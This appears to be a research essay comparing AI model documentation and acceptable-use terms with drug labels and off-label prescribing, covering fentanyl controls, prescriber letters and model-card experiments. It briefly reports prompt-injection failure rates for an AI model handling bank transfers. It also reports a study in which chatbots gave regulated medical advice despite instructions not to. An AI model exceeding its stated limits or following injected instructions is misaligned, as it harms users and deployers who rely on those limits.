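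Users responded differently when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of the plans. Some of those users simply wanted the work done another way, so the figure doesn't measure how alert users were to danger. But plans appear less often, come when the user expects to make a decision, and contain more to disagree with.

Suppose a bank reads the prompt-injection scores for GPT-6 Astra and responds by having staff approve every transfer. If 10,000 attacks would cause about 21 bad transfers and staff caught 13.6% of them, they would stop about three. Staff who review a few large transfers a day should do much better than testers clicking through dozens of commands, but a deployer that has one person approve every small payment may gain little protection.

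### Documents that people read once

Evidence on pop-up alerts applies well to permission prompts, because in both cases the same person sees many warnings a day, most of them false alarms, and can dismiss each with a click. It applies poorly to documents that a deployer reads once before choosing a model. System cards don't interrupt anyone, and a company that ignores them usually does so for reasons other than fatigue and may never have opened one.

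The main obstacle with documents is the time it takes to read them. At two minutes a page, a 200-page system card takes nearly seven hours. A company that read a card of that length for each version of Claude Fable released between June and November 2026 would have spent about 20 hours reading. A short summary of the risks that matter to deployers might help a company choosing its first model, but publishing fewer cards would not.

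Corrections and updates, however, arrive repeatedly. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which each extra message per week cut recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. OpenAI amended its Astra card six times in September 2026. A deployer that received an email about every such change from every supplier would be in much the same position as the trial's recipients.

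## Use outside the stated purpose

The risk figures in a drug label or a model card apply only to the purposes the document covers. A bleeding rate from trials in adults may be wrong for children, and an error rate from tests on English news articles may be wrong for medical notes in Polish. Anyone who uses the product for something else knows less about its risks than the disclosure suggests. Doctors prescribe drugs for purposes outside the label every day, often for good reasons, and regulators have long had to decide how much of this to allow.

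### Why doctors may prescribe off-label and makers may not freely promote it

The FDA regulates drugs and the companies that make them, while the states license and regulate doctors. Bodie (2021), in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains that a licensed doctor can therefore prescribe an approved drug for almost anything. Doctors may do this because trials left out children or because a disease is too rare for any company to pay for a trial. Many eye doctors treat macular degeneration with Avastin, a cancer drug, because Lucentis, which the same company sells for the eye condition, costs far more.

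Manufacturers are in a different position. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court ruling, sets out how the government has turned promotion into a crime:

1. Selling a "misbranded" drug is illegal, and a drug is misbranded if its label lacks adequate directions for its intended uses.
2. Regulators can infer the intended uses from what the company and its representatives say and do.
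3. If a sales representative recommends a sleep drug for chronic pain, pain becomes an intended use. The label has no directions for treating pain, so the drug is misbranded.

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative for narcolepsy that carries a boxed warning. In 2005 a doctor cooperating with investigators recorded him recommending it for fibromyalgia and other unapproved conditions, and a jury later convicted him. The appeals court threw out the conviction, with one judge dissenting, because prosecutors had treated his speech as the crime itself and not just as evidence of the drug's intended use. Promotion remains risky for companies. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion over the unlawful promotion of several drugs, unreported safety data and alleged false pricing, according to the Justice Department.

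According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*, FDA guidance from January 2025 allows companies to send doctors scientific information on unapproved uses, and the agency does not intend to treat that alone as evidence of a new intended use. The FDA still restricts promotion of those uses, partly to preserve the incentive to run trials. A company that could advertise a drug for any condition would have little reason to spend years proving that it works for a particular one.

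### How much off-label prescribing lacks good evidence

The standard American figures come from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006). The paper compares the diagnoses for which doctors prescribed 160 common drugs in 2001 with the drugs' approved uses. About 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that, or roughly 15% of all use, had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors also prescribe for many kinds of pain, 83% of use was off-label.

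Other estimates range from 12% to 38%, according to Bodie, partly because American doctors don't have to write the reason on a prescription, so researchers have to infer it. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a finding that off-label use made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval.

In cancer treatment, much off-label use is sound. Bodie describes researchers who compared the labels of 43 cancer drugs with a list that Medicare uses to decide what to pay for. Of the 451 uses on the list, 56% were off-label, and the researchers judged 91% of those to be well accepted. The comparison shows how far a label can lag behind medical practice, but it can't show how many cancer patients receive drugs on weak evidence, because the list contains only uses that experts have already accepted.

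*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) tested whether off-label use harms patients more often. The study followed 46,021 patients in Quebec whose clinics recorded the reason for each prescription, and counted harmful drug reactions while patients were taking their medicines.

| Type of use | Harmful reactions per 10,000 months of treatment | Risk compared with approved use, after adjustment |
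|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |

The difference between 12.5 and 19.7 is one extra reaction for about every 116 years of treatment, a small risk for one patient that adds up to many reactions across a country. Some of the difference may come from the patients rather than the prescribing, since people often receive a drug off-label after the approved ones have failed. The last two rows matter most for a comparison with AI. The extra risk was concentrated in uses without strong evidence. Uses with strong evidence had about the same risk as approved ones, although the interval includes a risk more than a third higher.

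### Off-label fentanyl in Spain

Spanish health authorities have tried several ways of reducing the dangerous off-label use of immediate-release fentanyl, an opioid 50 to 100 times stronger than morphine. Spain approves it only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take another opioid every day. In 2016, 40% of first prescriptions for it in primary care were for non-cancer pain.

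*Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* (García-Sempere, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) covers weekly prescriptions in the region of Valencia from 2015 to 2018. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* (Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri and colleagues, 2026) uses wholesalers' deliveries to pharmacies in Santa Cruz de Tenerife, a province of the Canary Islands. The Valencia figures below are for non-cancer pain prescriptions, while the Tenerife figures are for all immediate-release fentanyl from pharmacies.

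| Measure | What doctors had to do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, Valencia, January to March 2016 | Discuss questionable prescriptions with a pharmacist | 193 fewer prescriptions a week at once; a rise of 5 a week became a fall of 2 |
| Second review, Valencia, October to December 2017 | Also complete extra forms and obtain the patient's consent | A fall of 25 a week |
| National safety letter, February 2018 | Nothing new | Valencia: a rise of 2 a week. Tenerife: no clear change for over a year |
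| Change to prescribing software, Canary Islands, April 2019 | Link each new prescription to an approved use | Tenerife: down about a quarter in 22 months |
| National check, July 2021 | Get official approval before a pharmacy could dispense a new treatment | Tenerife: down nearly half in 18 months |

The letter did not cause the rise in Valencia. García-Sempere and colleagues allowed the trend to change when each measure began but not when a review ended. When prescribing recovered after the second review, their model could therefore place the turning point only at the start of the next measure, the letter. They attribute the turn to a rebound and to the letter's lack of effect. The one result in the letter's favour is that prescriptions for cancer patients who took no other opioid, which were also off-label, had been rising since the second review and levelled off after the letter. These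 were only about one in 19 of the off-label prescriptions.

The Tenerife study can't reliably measure the letter's effect because its data begin only a month before the letter. Use was flat or slightly up for the rest of 2018, so the letter is unlikely to have caused a large fall. The evidence for the stricter measures is better. The province's yearly use fell 55% between 2018 and 2022, against 34% for Spain as a whole, while its cancer death rate barely changed. Pozuelo and colleagues credit the regional software change with more effect than the national check, but their fitted figures show a steeper fall after the national check. They also had no data on diagnoses, so some of the fall may have been among cancer patients who needed the drug.

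The letter reminded doctors of a limit already on the label, which is roughly what a provider does when it repeats its list of out-of-scope uses. Prescribing fell when doctors had to justify an off-label prescription to someone or could not enter it at all, much as the warfarin alert worked best when it blocked the order. The second review in Valencia shows that such an effect can fade quickly, since prescribing began to recover soon after the checks stopped.

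### What "out of scope" means for a general-purpose model

A drug's label lists its approved uses, but a general-purpose model has no such list. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models for writing, programming, translation and many tasks that neither company has thought of, so "a purpose the documentation does not cover" could describe almost every use or none.

An out-of-scope statement is most useful when it gives a reason, but providers often leave the reason out. A line such as "not for medical diagnosis" may be a contractual ban, in which case the deployer has to stop or ask for permission. It may mean that the model did badly when tested on diagnosis, and a deployer would need strong safeguards. Or the provider may never have tested it on diagnosis, and a hospital with a few thousand old cases could run the tests itself.

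The stated purpose also belongs more to the finished product than to the model. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that in 2025 Prof Valmed became the first product based on a large language model to gain European certification as a medical device. It uses a version of ChatGPT to search a curated collection of guidelines and medical papers. A model can therefore be part of a certified medical device while the model's general documentation warns against clinical use. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's legal duties.

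Drug companies can't advertise a drug for a condition it isn't approved to treat, but AI providers mostly face no such rule. A provider can promote a model as a research assistant for any profession without a trial in that profession, as long as it doesn't break consumer law or the rules of a particular field. Those rules are strictest in medicine.

### General chatbots in medicine

*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that general-purpose models usually come with a statement that people should not use them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly does. In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions generally needs FDA authorisation, except for some tools whose recommendations a health professional can check without relying mainly on the software.

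Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, tested whether two popular models would avoid giving the kind of advice that would require authorisation as a medical device, which neither model had. Both readily gave such advice despite being instructed to comply with the FDA's guidelines. According to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, this happened most often in simulated emergencies, when a clinician has the least time to check the reasoning.

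The study tested whether the advice was of a regulated kind, not whether it was correct. Researchers posed the questions, so the results don't show how often real clinicians ask them. A model may exceed a limit stated in its documentation, or even in its own instructions. The two models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow instructions better, so a deployer that relies on such instructions should test its own set-up.

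A stricter reading of the exemption would rule out language models altogether. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that clinicians can't review the basis of a model's advice, because the model's explanation is more generated text, not a record of how it reached the answer. The citations may also be invented, or real but irrelevant to the claim. This is a strong objection to trusting the explanation, but a weaker one when a doctor reads the cited guideline, which is the kind of check the exemption is meant to ensure.

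Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, apply the idea of intended use to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. They argue that the FDA should regulate it as a device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral to care, and because it lacks real safeguards. The government argued similarly in drug cases that a company's conduct could establish an intended use that its label left out. If regulators accepted this argument for ChatGPT Health, disclaimers would protect providers much less than they might hope.

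### What a provider can do when it hosts the model

Drug companies have little control over individual prescriptions. The FDA allowed only one pharmacy, in Missouri, to distribute Xyrem nationwide, an unusual restriction meant to help the agency identify patients with side effects. Doctors could still prescribe the drug for unapproved conditions, which is why Caronia was recommending it for those uses.

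A provider that runs a model on its own servers has much more control, because every request passes through those servers. It can scan requests for forbidden uses, have the model refuse one request while answering the next, withhold a feature from some customers, or close an account. In August 2025, Anthropic reported banning the accounts of a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. A drug company has no comparable way to take a medicine back from one customer who misuses it.

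Reports of this kind show that providers do act, but not what share of misuse they catch, because nobody knows how much goes unnoticed. Extortion is easier to recognise than most breaches of an acceptable use policy, such as skipping the professional review that Anthropic has required for legal, medical and financial advice. Requests from a firm whose lawyers read every answer look the same as those from a firm that forwards the answers unread. To tell the firms apart, Anthropic would have to ask for evidence, as Valencia's pharmacists did when they contacted prescribers one by one.

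Valencia later changed its prescribing software so that doctors must declare when a fentanyl prescription is off-label. A provider could similarly ask each business customer to state its purpose when it opens an account and to report any later change. Some customers would lie or forget, but the provider could compare the stated purpose with the customer's requests, and a false statement would make it easier to justify closing the account.

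### What happens to the terms when anyone can download the model

None of these controls works on a model if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The model runs on the deployer's own computers, so the provider can't see requests or cut off access, and a skilled deployer can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The licence may still forbid certain uses, and the provider can sue a deployer it finds breaking the terms.

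Licence restrictions often disappear as people modify and share models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which models were made from others. In about 15% of 320,065 cases, the modified model had a different licence from its parent, and most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the terms. When developers changed the licence on a model made from Gemma, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard licences that have no such limits.

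Cards for modified models were also about half as long as their parent models' cards on average, and about 30% contained a phrase showing that software had generated them. A deployer that picks a modified model may therefore never see the original list of out-of-scope uses, even if the first provider wrote it carefully.

Developers who build a model into an application almost never carry the model's use restrictions over into the application's licence. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for projects whose code called one of the more popular Hugging Face models, and found 136,375. They compared each project's licence with the model's. In 35.5% of cases, the project's licence was more permissive and dropped restrictions that came with the model. When the model had an AI licence that restricts particular uses, the project kept a licence of that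 type only 0.4% of the time.

The 0.4% figure probably overstates how often developers broke the licence terms. These licences generally let developers put their own code under a different licence, provided they include the model's terms. An automated search of licence files could miss terms that appear elsewhere. Many projects may also contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence still appears. The figure is better evidence that people who find the application on GitHub will seldom learn from its licence that some uses are forbidden.

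Carelessness seems a more likely cause of these licence conflicts than defiance. Jewitt and colleagues' tool for suggesting compatible licences found a solution for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, which fits the data, though they did not ask any developers. Neither study looked at what people did with the software, and a project can drop a restriction, such as the clause on sexual chatbots, without being used for the purpose it prohibits.

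### What would count as harmful off-label use of AI

In the Quebec study, the extra harm came mainly from uses without strong evidence, so not every out-of-scope use of AI should be counted as harmful. Approval doesn't guarantee that a use is safe, either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI medical devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024, of which 24% had no clinical performance study and only 2% had a randomised trial.

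A better test is whether the deployer has good evidence that the model works for that purpose, and what happens to people if it doesn't. For example, a housing charity might want to translate letters to tenants into Somali with a model whose provider published test results for 14 other languages. If a Somali-speaking caseworker checks 200 translations and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1.5%, and the charity knows more about this use than the provider does. If the charity sends out translated eviction advice without checking, it has no good evidence that the advice is accurate, and a tenant may miss a court date.

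Deployers can often gather such evidence far more easily than doctors can. A family doctor can't run a trial of gabapentin for hot flushes, but the charity can finish its test in a week. Small tests miss rare faults, though. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 480 attempts, as GPT-6 Astra did with prompt injection, a test of 200 attempts has about a two in three chance of missing it. When one error can kill or ruin someone, deployers need much larger tests or a person who checks each result.

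China's Physician Law of 2021 allows off-label prescribing in special circumstances if medical evidence supports it and the patient consents. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* cites records from one hospital's obstetrics department, where off-label use without enough evidence fell within a year from 30.00% to 9.03% among inpatients and from 8.29% to 2.51% among outpatients. One department measured once before and once after is weak evidence that the law caused the drop, and the rates may already have been falling. But the hospital could count poorly supported uses separately from the rest, which no one yet does for AI.

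Forbidden uses need separate treatment because providers may ban them for reasons unrelated to performance. A sexual chatbot built on Gemma could work well and still break Gemma's terms. Whether it harms anyone depends on who uses it and how, so an accuracy test would not be enough to tell. A provider may also forbid a use mainly to protect its reputation or business. Researchers who counted every breach of a licence or policy as harmful would overstate the danger and miss permitted uses that nobody has tested.

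A good trial of gabapentin from 2001 still applies today, but the charity will need to repeat its check whenever the provider replaces the model.

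## Experiments that changed the disclosure

Spanish regulators sent their fentanyl letter to every doctor at once, so researchers could only compare prescribing before and after it. An experiment gives some readers a new document, or the old one in a new form, and changes nothing for the rest. If the assignment is random, publicity and rival products affect both groups alike, so a large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the document. Drug researchers have run such experiments since the early 1980s, and AI researchers since about 2020.

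### A table in place of the small print

A prescription drug advertisement in an American magazine comes with a page of risk information in small print, called the brief summary. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, designed a replacement called the drug facts box, a one-page table showing how often each main benefit and harm occurred in people who took the drug and in people who took a placebo. WMRA (2014), a public radio station, described the box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, which shows that people on the drug took 30 minutes to fall asleep and lists the time for people on a placebo beside it.

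Schwartz and Woloshin tested the box in two randomised trials published in 2009. Adults aged 35 to 70 received advertisements for two real drugs, some with the ordinary summary and some with facts boxes, and posted back a questionnaire. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, 231 people compared heartburn medicines and 219 compared drugs for preventing heart disease. Woloshin told WMRA that 68% of people with the box chose the objectively better drug, against about 30% of those with the standard information. In the heart trial, 72% of the facts box group correctly judged how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the others. Dartmouth Medicine, the medical school's magazine, reports that 65% of the people without the box overestimated that benefit by a factor of ten or more.

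However, *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a later randomised trial, points out that the ordinary document in earlier experiments lacked the figures on benefits and harms that the facts box contained. This trial gave two groups the same facts, one in a table and the other in prose. The table group understood the facts better and remembered slightly more six weeks later, but the two groups made similar treatment choices. Adding the figures therefore probably did more to change choices in the 2009 trials than putting them in a table.

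Participants in those trials imagined having heartburn and named the medicine they would want. Nobody took a drug as a result, and a real patient would also need a doctor to prescribe it. Most research on drug information for patients also stops short of measuring what people do. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, a 2018 randomised survey that included two versions of the facts box, measured what readers understood about side effects, not what they did. In *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) report that patients still often overestimate the benefits of medicines and underestimate the harms. They also warn that a document can look simple and still leave out something critical, so its writers need to test it on its intended readers.

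### Letters and visits to doctors

Researchers who study doctors have better data than questionnaires, because insurers record every prescription they pay for. Adam Sacarny and colleagues used Medicare's records in two trials of letters to heavy prescribers, with opposite results.

In their earlier trial, published in 2016, Sacarny and colleagues studied about 1,500 doctors who prescribed far more of certain tightly controlled drugs, mainly strong opioids and stimulants, than others in their field. Medicare wrote to a randomly chosen half of them to point this out. The researchers found no effect on prescribing over the next three months and could rule out a fall of more than about 5%.

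The later trial, from 2018, concerned quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often prescribe to older people for uses with little supporting evidence, such as treating poor sleep. Its label has a boxed warning about deaths among older patients with dementia. Sacarny and colleagues picked the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine. Half received three letters stating that they prescribed much more of it than their peers and that Medicare was reviewing their prescribing. The other half received an unrelated letter. Over nine months, the first group prescribed 11.1% fewer days of quetiapine than the second. After two years the gap had grown to 15.6%.

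The second trial differed from the first in several ways, so it is hard to say what made the letters work. Medicare sent three letters instead of one and mentioned a review, which may have frightened doctors more than it informed them. The drugs also differed, and a doctor can more easily stop prescribing a sleeping aid than take a patient in pain off an opioid.

The letters reduced quetiapine use more among patients without a good medical reason to take it, which few of the official warnings achieved. Over nine months, these patients received 5.9% fewer days of the drug, while those with a good reason received 2.4% fewer. Deaths and hospital stays were similar in the two groups, and doctors did not switch patients to other antipsychotics. Some patients with a good reason for the drug evidently still lost it, so the letters also caused spillover, though less than a general warning might.

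In England, Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) found a smaller effect from a similar approach. The chief medical officer wrote to some family practices that prescribed antibiotics at a higher rate than 80% of practices in their area. Among 1,581 practices, those that received the letter prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotics over the following six months than those that did not. Because a letter costs almost nothing, a reduction of this size is worthwhile across a country.

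From these letters, doctors learned something about themselves that no drug label can contain, and little or nothing new about the drugs. A provider that hosts its own model could do something similar because it can see how customers use the model. For instance, it could write to companies whose agents run without human approval far more often than those of similar companies. It could mention, as Medicare did, that it was reviewing their accounts, and it could send the letters to a random half of the companies first to see whether the letters worked.

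In 1983, Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai, who later worked on the antidepressant studies, published a trial with 435 doctors in four American states. Every doctor prescribed a lot of at least one of three types of drug that Avorn and Soumerai considered overused, including a weak opioid painkiller. Specially trained pharmacists visited one group of doctors, bringing leaflets designed to look like advertising. A second group received only the leaflets, by post, and a third received nothing. Visits cost more than letters, but the visited doctors cut their prescribing of the drugs by 14% compared with the third group, and the effect lasted at least nine months. The leaflets alone had no detectable effect.

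Later trials of such visits found smaller gains. A 2007 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which compiles medical evidence, covered 69 studies and found that visits typically produced a gain of about 5 percentage points in the share of prescribing decisions that followed the advice. The results were unusually consistent across trials. A visitor can answer the doctor's objections and suggest a specific alternative, which helps with the steps that come after reading. Winecoff and Bogen's AI practitioners do something similar when they skim the documentation and then question the developers in a meeting.

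### Adding cards to 42 popular models

Nearly all of the AI experiments involve volunteers reading documents for a researcher. The main exception is *What's documented in AI?*, in which Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) measured what real users did on Hugging Face. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, all with no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards of about 600 words, spending 40 minutes on each. They uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. The comparison group was 92 other models, drawn at random from those that met the same conditions and left unchanged.

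A few models on Hugging Face have enormous numbers of downloads, and they would dominate any simple average. Liang and colleagues therefore divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average over the three weeks before the new cards. A model with no change scores 1, and one with 10% more downloads scores 1.1. They then fitted this equation, known as a difference-in-differences:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × (Treated × After)

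Y is a model's score. "Treated" equals 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others, and "After" equals 1 for the three weeks after the upload and 0 for the three weeks before. The terms work as follows:

- **β₀** is the average score of the comparison models before the upload. Because of the division, it is 1.
- **β₁** is the gap between the two groups before the upload. The division makes this 0.
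- **β₂** is the change in the comparison models, which would include a general boom or slump in downloads.
- **β₃** is the extra change in the models with new cards, and so the estimated effect of the cards.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.4% for the comparison models (β₂ = 0.024) and 2.2% for the models with new cards, so the estimated effect of the cards (β₃) was about −0.002, or essentially zero. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for the models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the comparison models. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.01). However, the 29.0% is β₂ plus β₃, so the effect of the cards is 29.0% minus any rise in the comparison models.

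Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not convincing, because Thanksgiving 2022 fell on 24 November, in the three weeks after both uploads. A holiday would also have slowed downloads of the comparison models, which are included to remove such shared changes. Chance is a likelier explanation for the contrast between the batches, since 16 models is a small group and a surge in two or three of them could raise the average considerably. Weighting the two batches by their number of models gives a rise of about 12%, nearly all of it from the second batch. Liang and colleagues themselves call for larger, randomised studies.

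Even a solid increase in downloads would be weak evidence about safety. A new card can include instructions for running the model, and those alone could attract users. A hospital that learned from a card that nobody had tested the model on medical notes might decide not to use it, which would lower downloads. A company that read about a weakness and added a check on the model's output would still download the model. A card could therefore make deployers more careful while downloads rose, fell or stayed level. Downloads are also a poor count of users, because one company's software may download the same model many times.

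The equivalent drug experiment would add a full label to a medicine that had none and then count sales. Higher sales would please the manufacturer, but a regulator would want to know which patients were taking the medicine.

### Better documents and better arguments

Other researchers have tested whether people reason better about an AI system when they have a better account of its risks. In *Impact Assessment Card (2025)*, 235 Americans recruited online read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. Each person got a one-page card for one system and a longer report with the same content for the other. The 65 developers and 65 compliance experts among them then wrote to an imaginary ethics committee to recommend the system or advise against it. The other 105, a rough cross-section of the American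 public, wrote to the company running the system to thank it or ask it to remove the system.

Two researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had seen. They gave high marks for a clear recommendation with specific arguments about risks, benefits and safeguards.

| Group | Email score with the report | Email score with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card |
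|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| General public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

In every group, people scored at least a point higher with the card than with the report, and took less time. Missing facts could explain the gap for the drug facts box, but not here, because the card and the report covered the same ground. Compliance experts did best, and they are probably the closest of the groups to the people at a deployer who read such documents. Still, 42% of the experts and 42% of the developers preferred the report, and some people who complained about the card said it had too little detail for a complex decision.

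The marks measure how well people argued, so an eloquent email in favour of a dangerous system could score 5. Nobody could have marked the decisions themselves, because the systems were imaginary and had no record of harm. The writers also had to persuade a committee, which may have given them more reason to look for arguments than a busy product manager has.

*RiskRAG (2025)* came closer to what a deployer does, because participants had to choose a model. RiskRAG is a program that writes the risk section of a model card. It searches for cards of similar models and news of accidents with similar systems, then has OpenAI's GPT-4o adapt the risks it finds. It links each risk to particular uses and safeguards, and puts risks that have already caused harm near the top. The researchers chose these features after asking 16 AI developers what they wanted from a model card.

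The main test of RiskRAG involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each person chose between two models for a job, such as writing subtitles for broadcasts, using only a short description of each. They then read an account of a real accident, such as a speech model inventing violent language during pauses, and a risk document for each model. The document was either the original model card's risk section or RiskRAG's version. Finally, they could change their choice, and they explained it. Everyone did this twice, once with each kind of document.

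Developers and designers who had RiskRAG's version named more risks and explained their choices better, and developers also proposed more safeguards. Media professionals scored higher too, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of the increase in named risks is expected, because RiskRAG's documents cover more risks and people can copy them. The increase in safeguards is more interesting, because it is the closest result in these experiments to the prediction that deployers will keep a model and change what surrounds it.

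RiskRAG's version had only a slight effect on the choice itself. With it, 82% of developers changed their minds, against 76% with the ordinary card, a difference of about two people. Among designers it was 70% against 62%, or about three people, and media professionals did not switch more with RiskRAG. The researchers had deliberately picked models of similar quality, so switching was neither right nor wrong. The high rates in both conditions don't show that ordinary cards are effective, because everyone had just read about an accident and been invited to reconsider, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without a risk document.

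Developers and media professionals also felt less confident in their choices after reading. Confidence fell more with RiskRAG, though the difference was not significant, and the researchers took the drop as a sign of caution. Lower confidence could be useful if it led someone to test a model more before putting it into a broadcast system, but it could also just reflect confusion, and the experiment ended too early to tell which.

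RiskRAG could also add to overwarning. When the researchers compared its output with well-written cards, only about one in five of the risks it retrieved matched a risk in the original card. On a close look at ten popular models, they judged most of the extra risks relevant, and a later step in the program removes some that don't apply. Putting the serious risks first should also limit the harm from overwarning.

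Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested an earlier step, whether people notice a problem at all. Winecoff and Bogen's finding that documentation helped people notice ethical problems in a dataset comes from this experiment. Boyd asked 23 engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to spot repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". The training photos were deliberately unbalanced, with about 71% showing men and 89% showing white people. Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet, a document that describes how a dataset was created and what it contains. All the participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked, and Boyd asked about ethics only at the end, so as not to give the subject away.

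Engineers with a datasheet also noticed the problems earlier and relied on it heavily to understand them. The datasheet made some of this easy by stating that the photos were mostly of white men. It also stated that the people in the photos had not necessarily agreed to this use, without calling this a problem. It left out other problems that Boyd had planted, such as the privacy of the shops' customers. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so engineers in both groups may have been unusually alert to racial bias.

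According to Mishra (2021), a student presentation on the study, all but one of the engineers who received a datasheet opened it. An engineer who has agreed to spend an hour on a task and has three things to look at will usually look at all three, but few developers can count on deployers opening their system cards that reliably.

Better documentation could also affect the people who write it. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool that reminds data scientists to fill in the neglected parts of a model card, especially those on ethics, as they write code. In a laboratory test with 16 people, those who had the tool thought more carefully about the model's context and ethical risks. This weakly supports the prediction that providers change more while preparing a disclosure than deployers do after reading it. The participants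 were building a model for the test, and thinking more about a risk does not mean fixing it.

### Choosing from a pool of good and bad systems

In the studies so far, participants' choices had no consequences for them. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) paid people for good choices. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin blemish was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth 10 pence, and a wrong one earned nothing.

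Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were "lemons", the economists' name for bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones. Participants did not know how many there were. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon only 15%. Some groups saw no information about the systems. Others saw each system's accuracy in earlier tests, which Erlei and colleagues call partial disclosure. These scores were an imperfect guide, because a third of the lemons had done well in the tests. Those lemons had been trained on poor data and failed on new cases, as a model can when a deployer uses it on material unlike its test questions.

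A low score always meant a lemon, so a sensible participant would ignore every low-scoring system. The high scorers were seven good systems and one lemon when the pool had three lemons, and one good system and three lemons when it had nine. The last column below gives the share of lemons a participant would get by picking at random from the high scorers.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Decisions handed to a lemon, no information | Decisions handed to a lemon, accuracy shown | Random pick from the high scorers |
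|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

The first two columns of results are shares of the decisions that people handed over, not of all decisions. People used the scores well. They did better than a random pick when lemons were rare, about the same with six lemons, and somewhat worse with nine. Erlei and colleagues judge them more harshly, describing the figure for nine lemons as 55 points too high. Their benchmark appears to be the three high-scoring lemons as a share of all ten systems, which nobody who saw only the scores could have achieved.

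The scores had no significant effect on how often people used AI. With or without them, participants handed over about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons and about a third when there were nine. The scores instead helped participants choose better systems. With three lemons, participants who saw the scores earned about 36 extra coins for every ten decisions, or slightly more than one extra correct answer. With six lemons they earned about 24 extra coins, and with nine the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. With nine lemons, the best response was to stop using the systems, because a random pick from the high scorers would have been right about 34% of the time, while Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

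Another 30 people faced nine lemons and one good system, but could also see the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system for certain. This information helped a great deal, and only 7.7% of the decisions they handed over went to a lemon. But they still made 42% of the decisions themselves, although the good system was right 90% of the time, and so earned about 20% less than they could have. Overconfidence and a wish to stay in control may be among the reasons.

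A company comparing models faces a similar problem, but with worse information. In the experiment every system had to display its true score, whereas an AI provider with a poor score can usually leave it out. The experiment is therefore better evidence for requiring every provider to publish the same score than for the current voluntary cards. Its participants were also individuals deciding for themselves, and a company that has already built a product on one model can't switch to another between one decision and the next.

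### Prescriptions against answers in a session

The two fields measured very different things.

| Experiment | Who chose | What researchers measured | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
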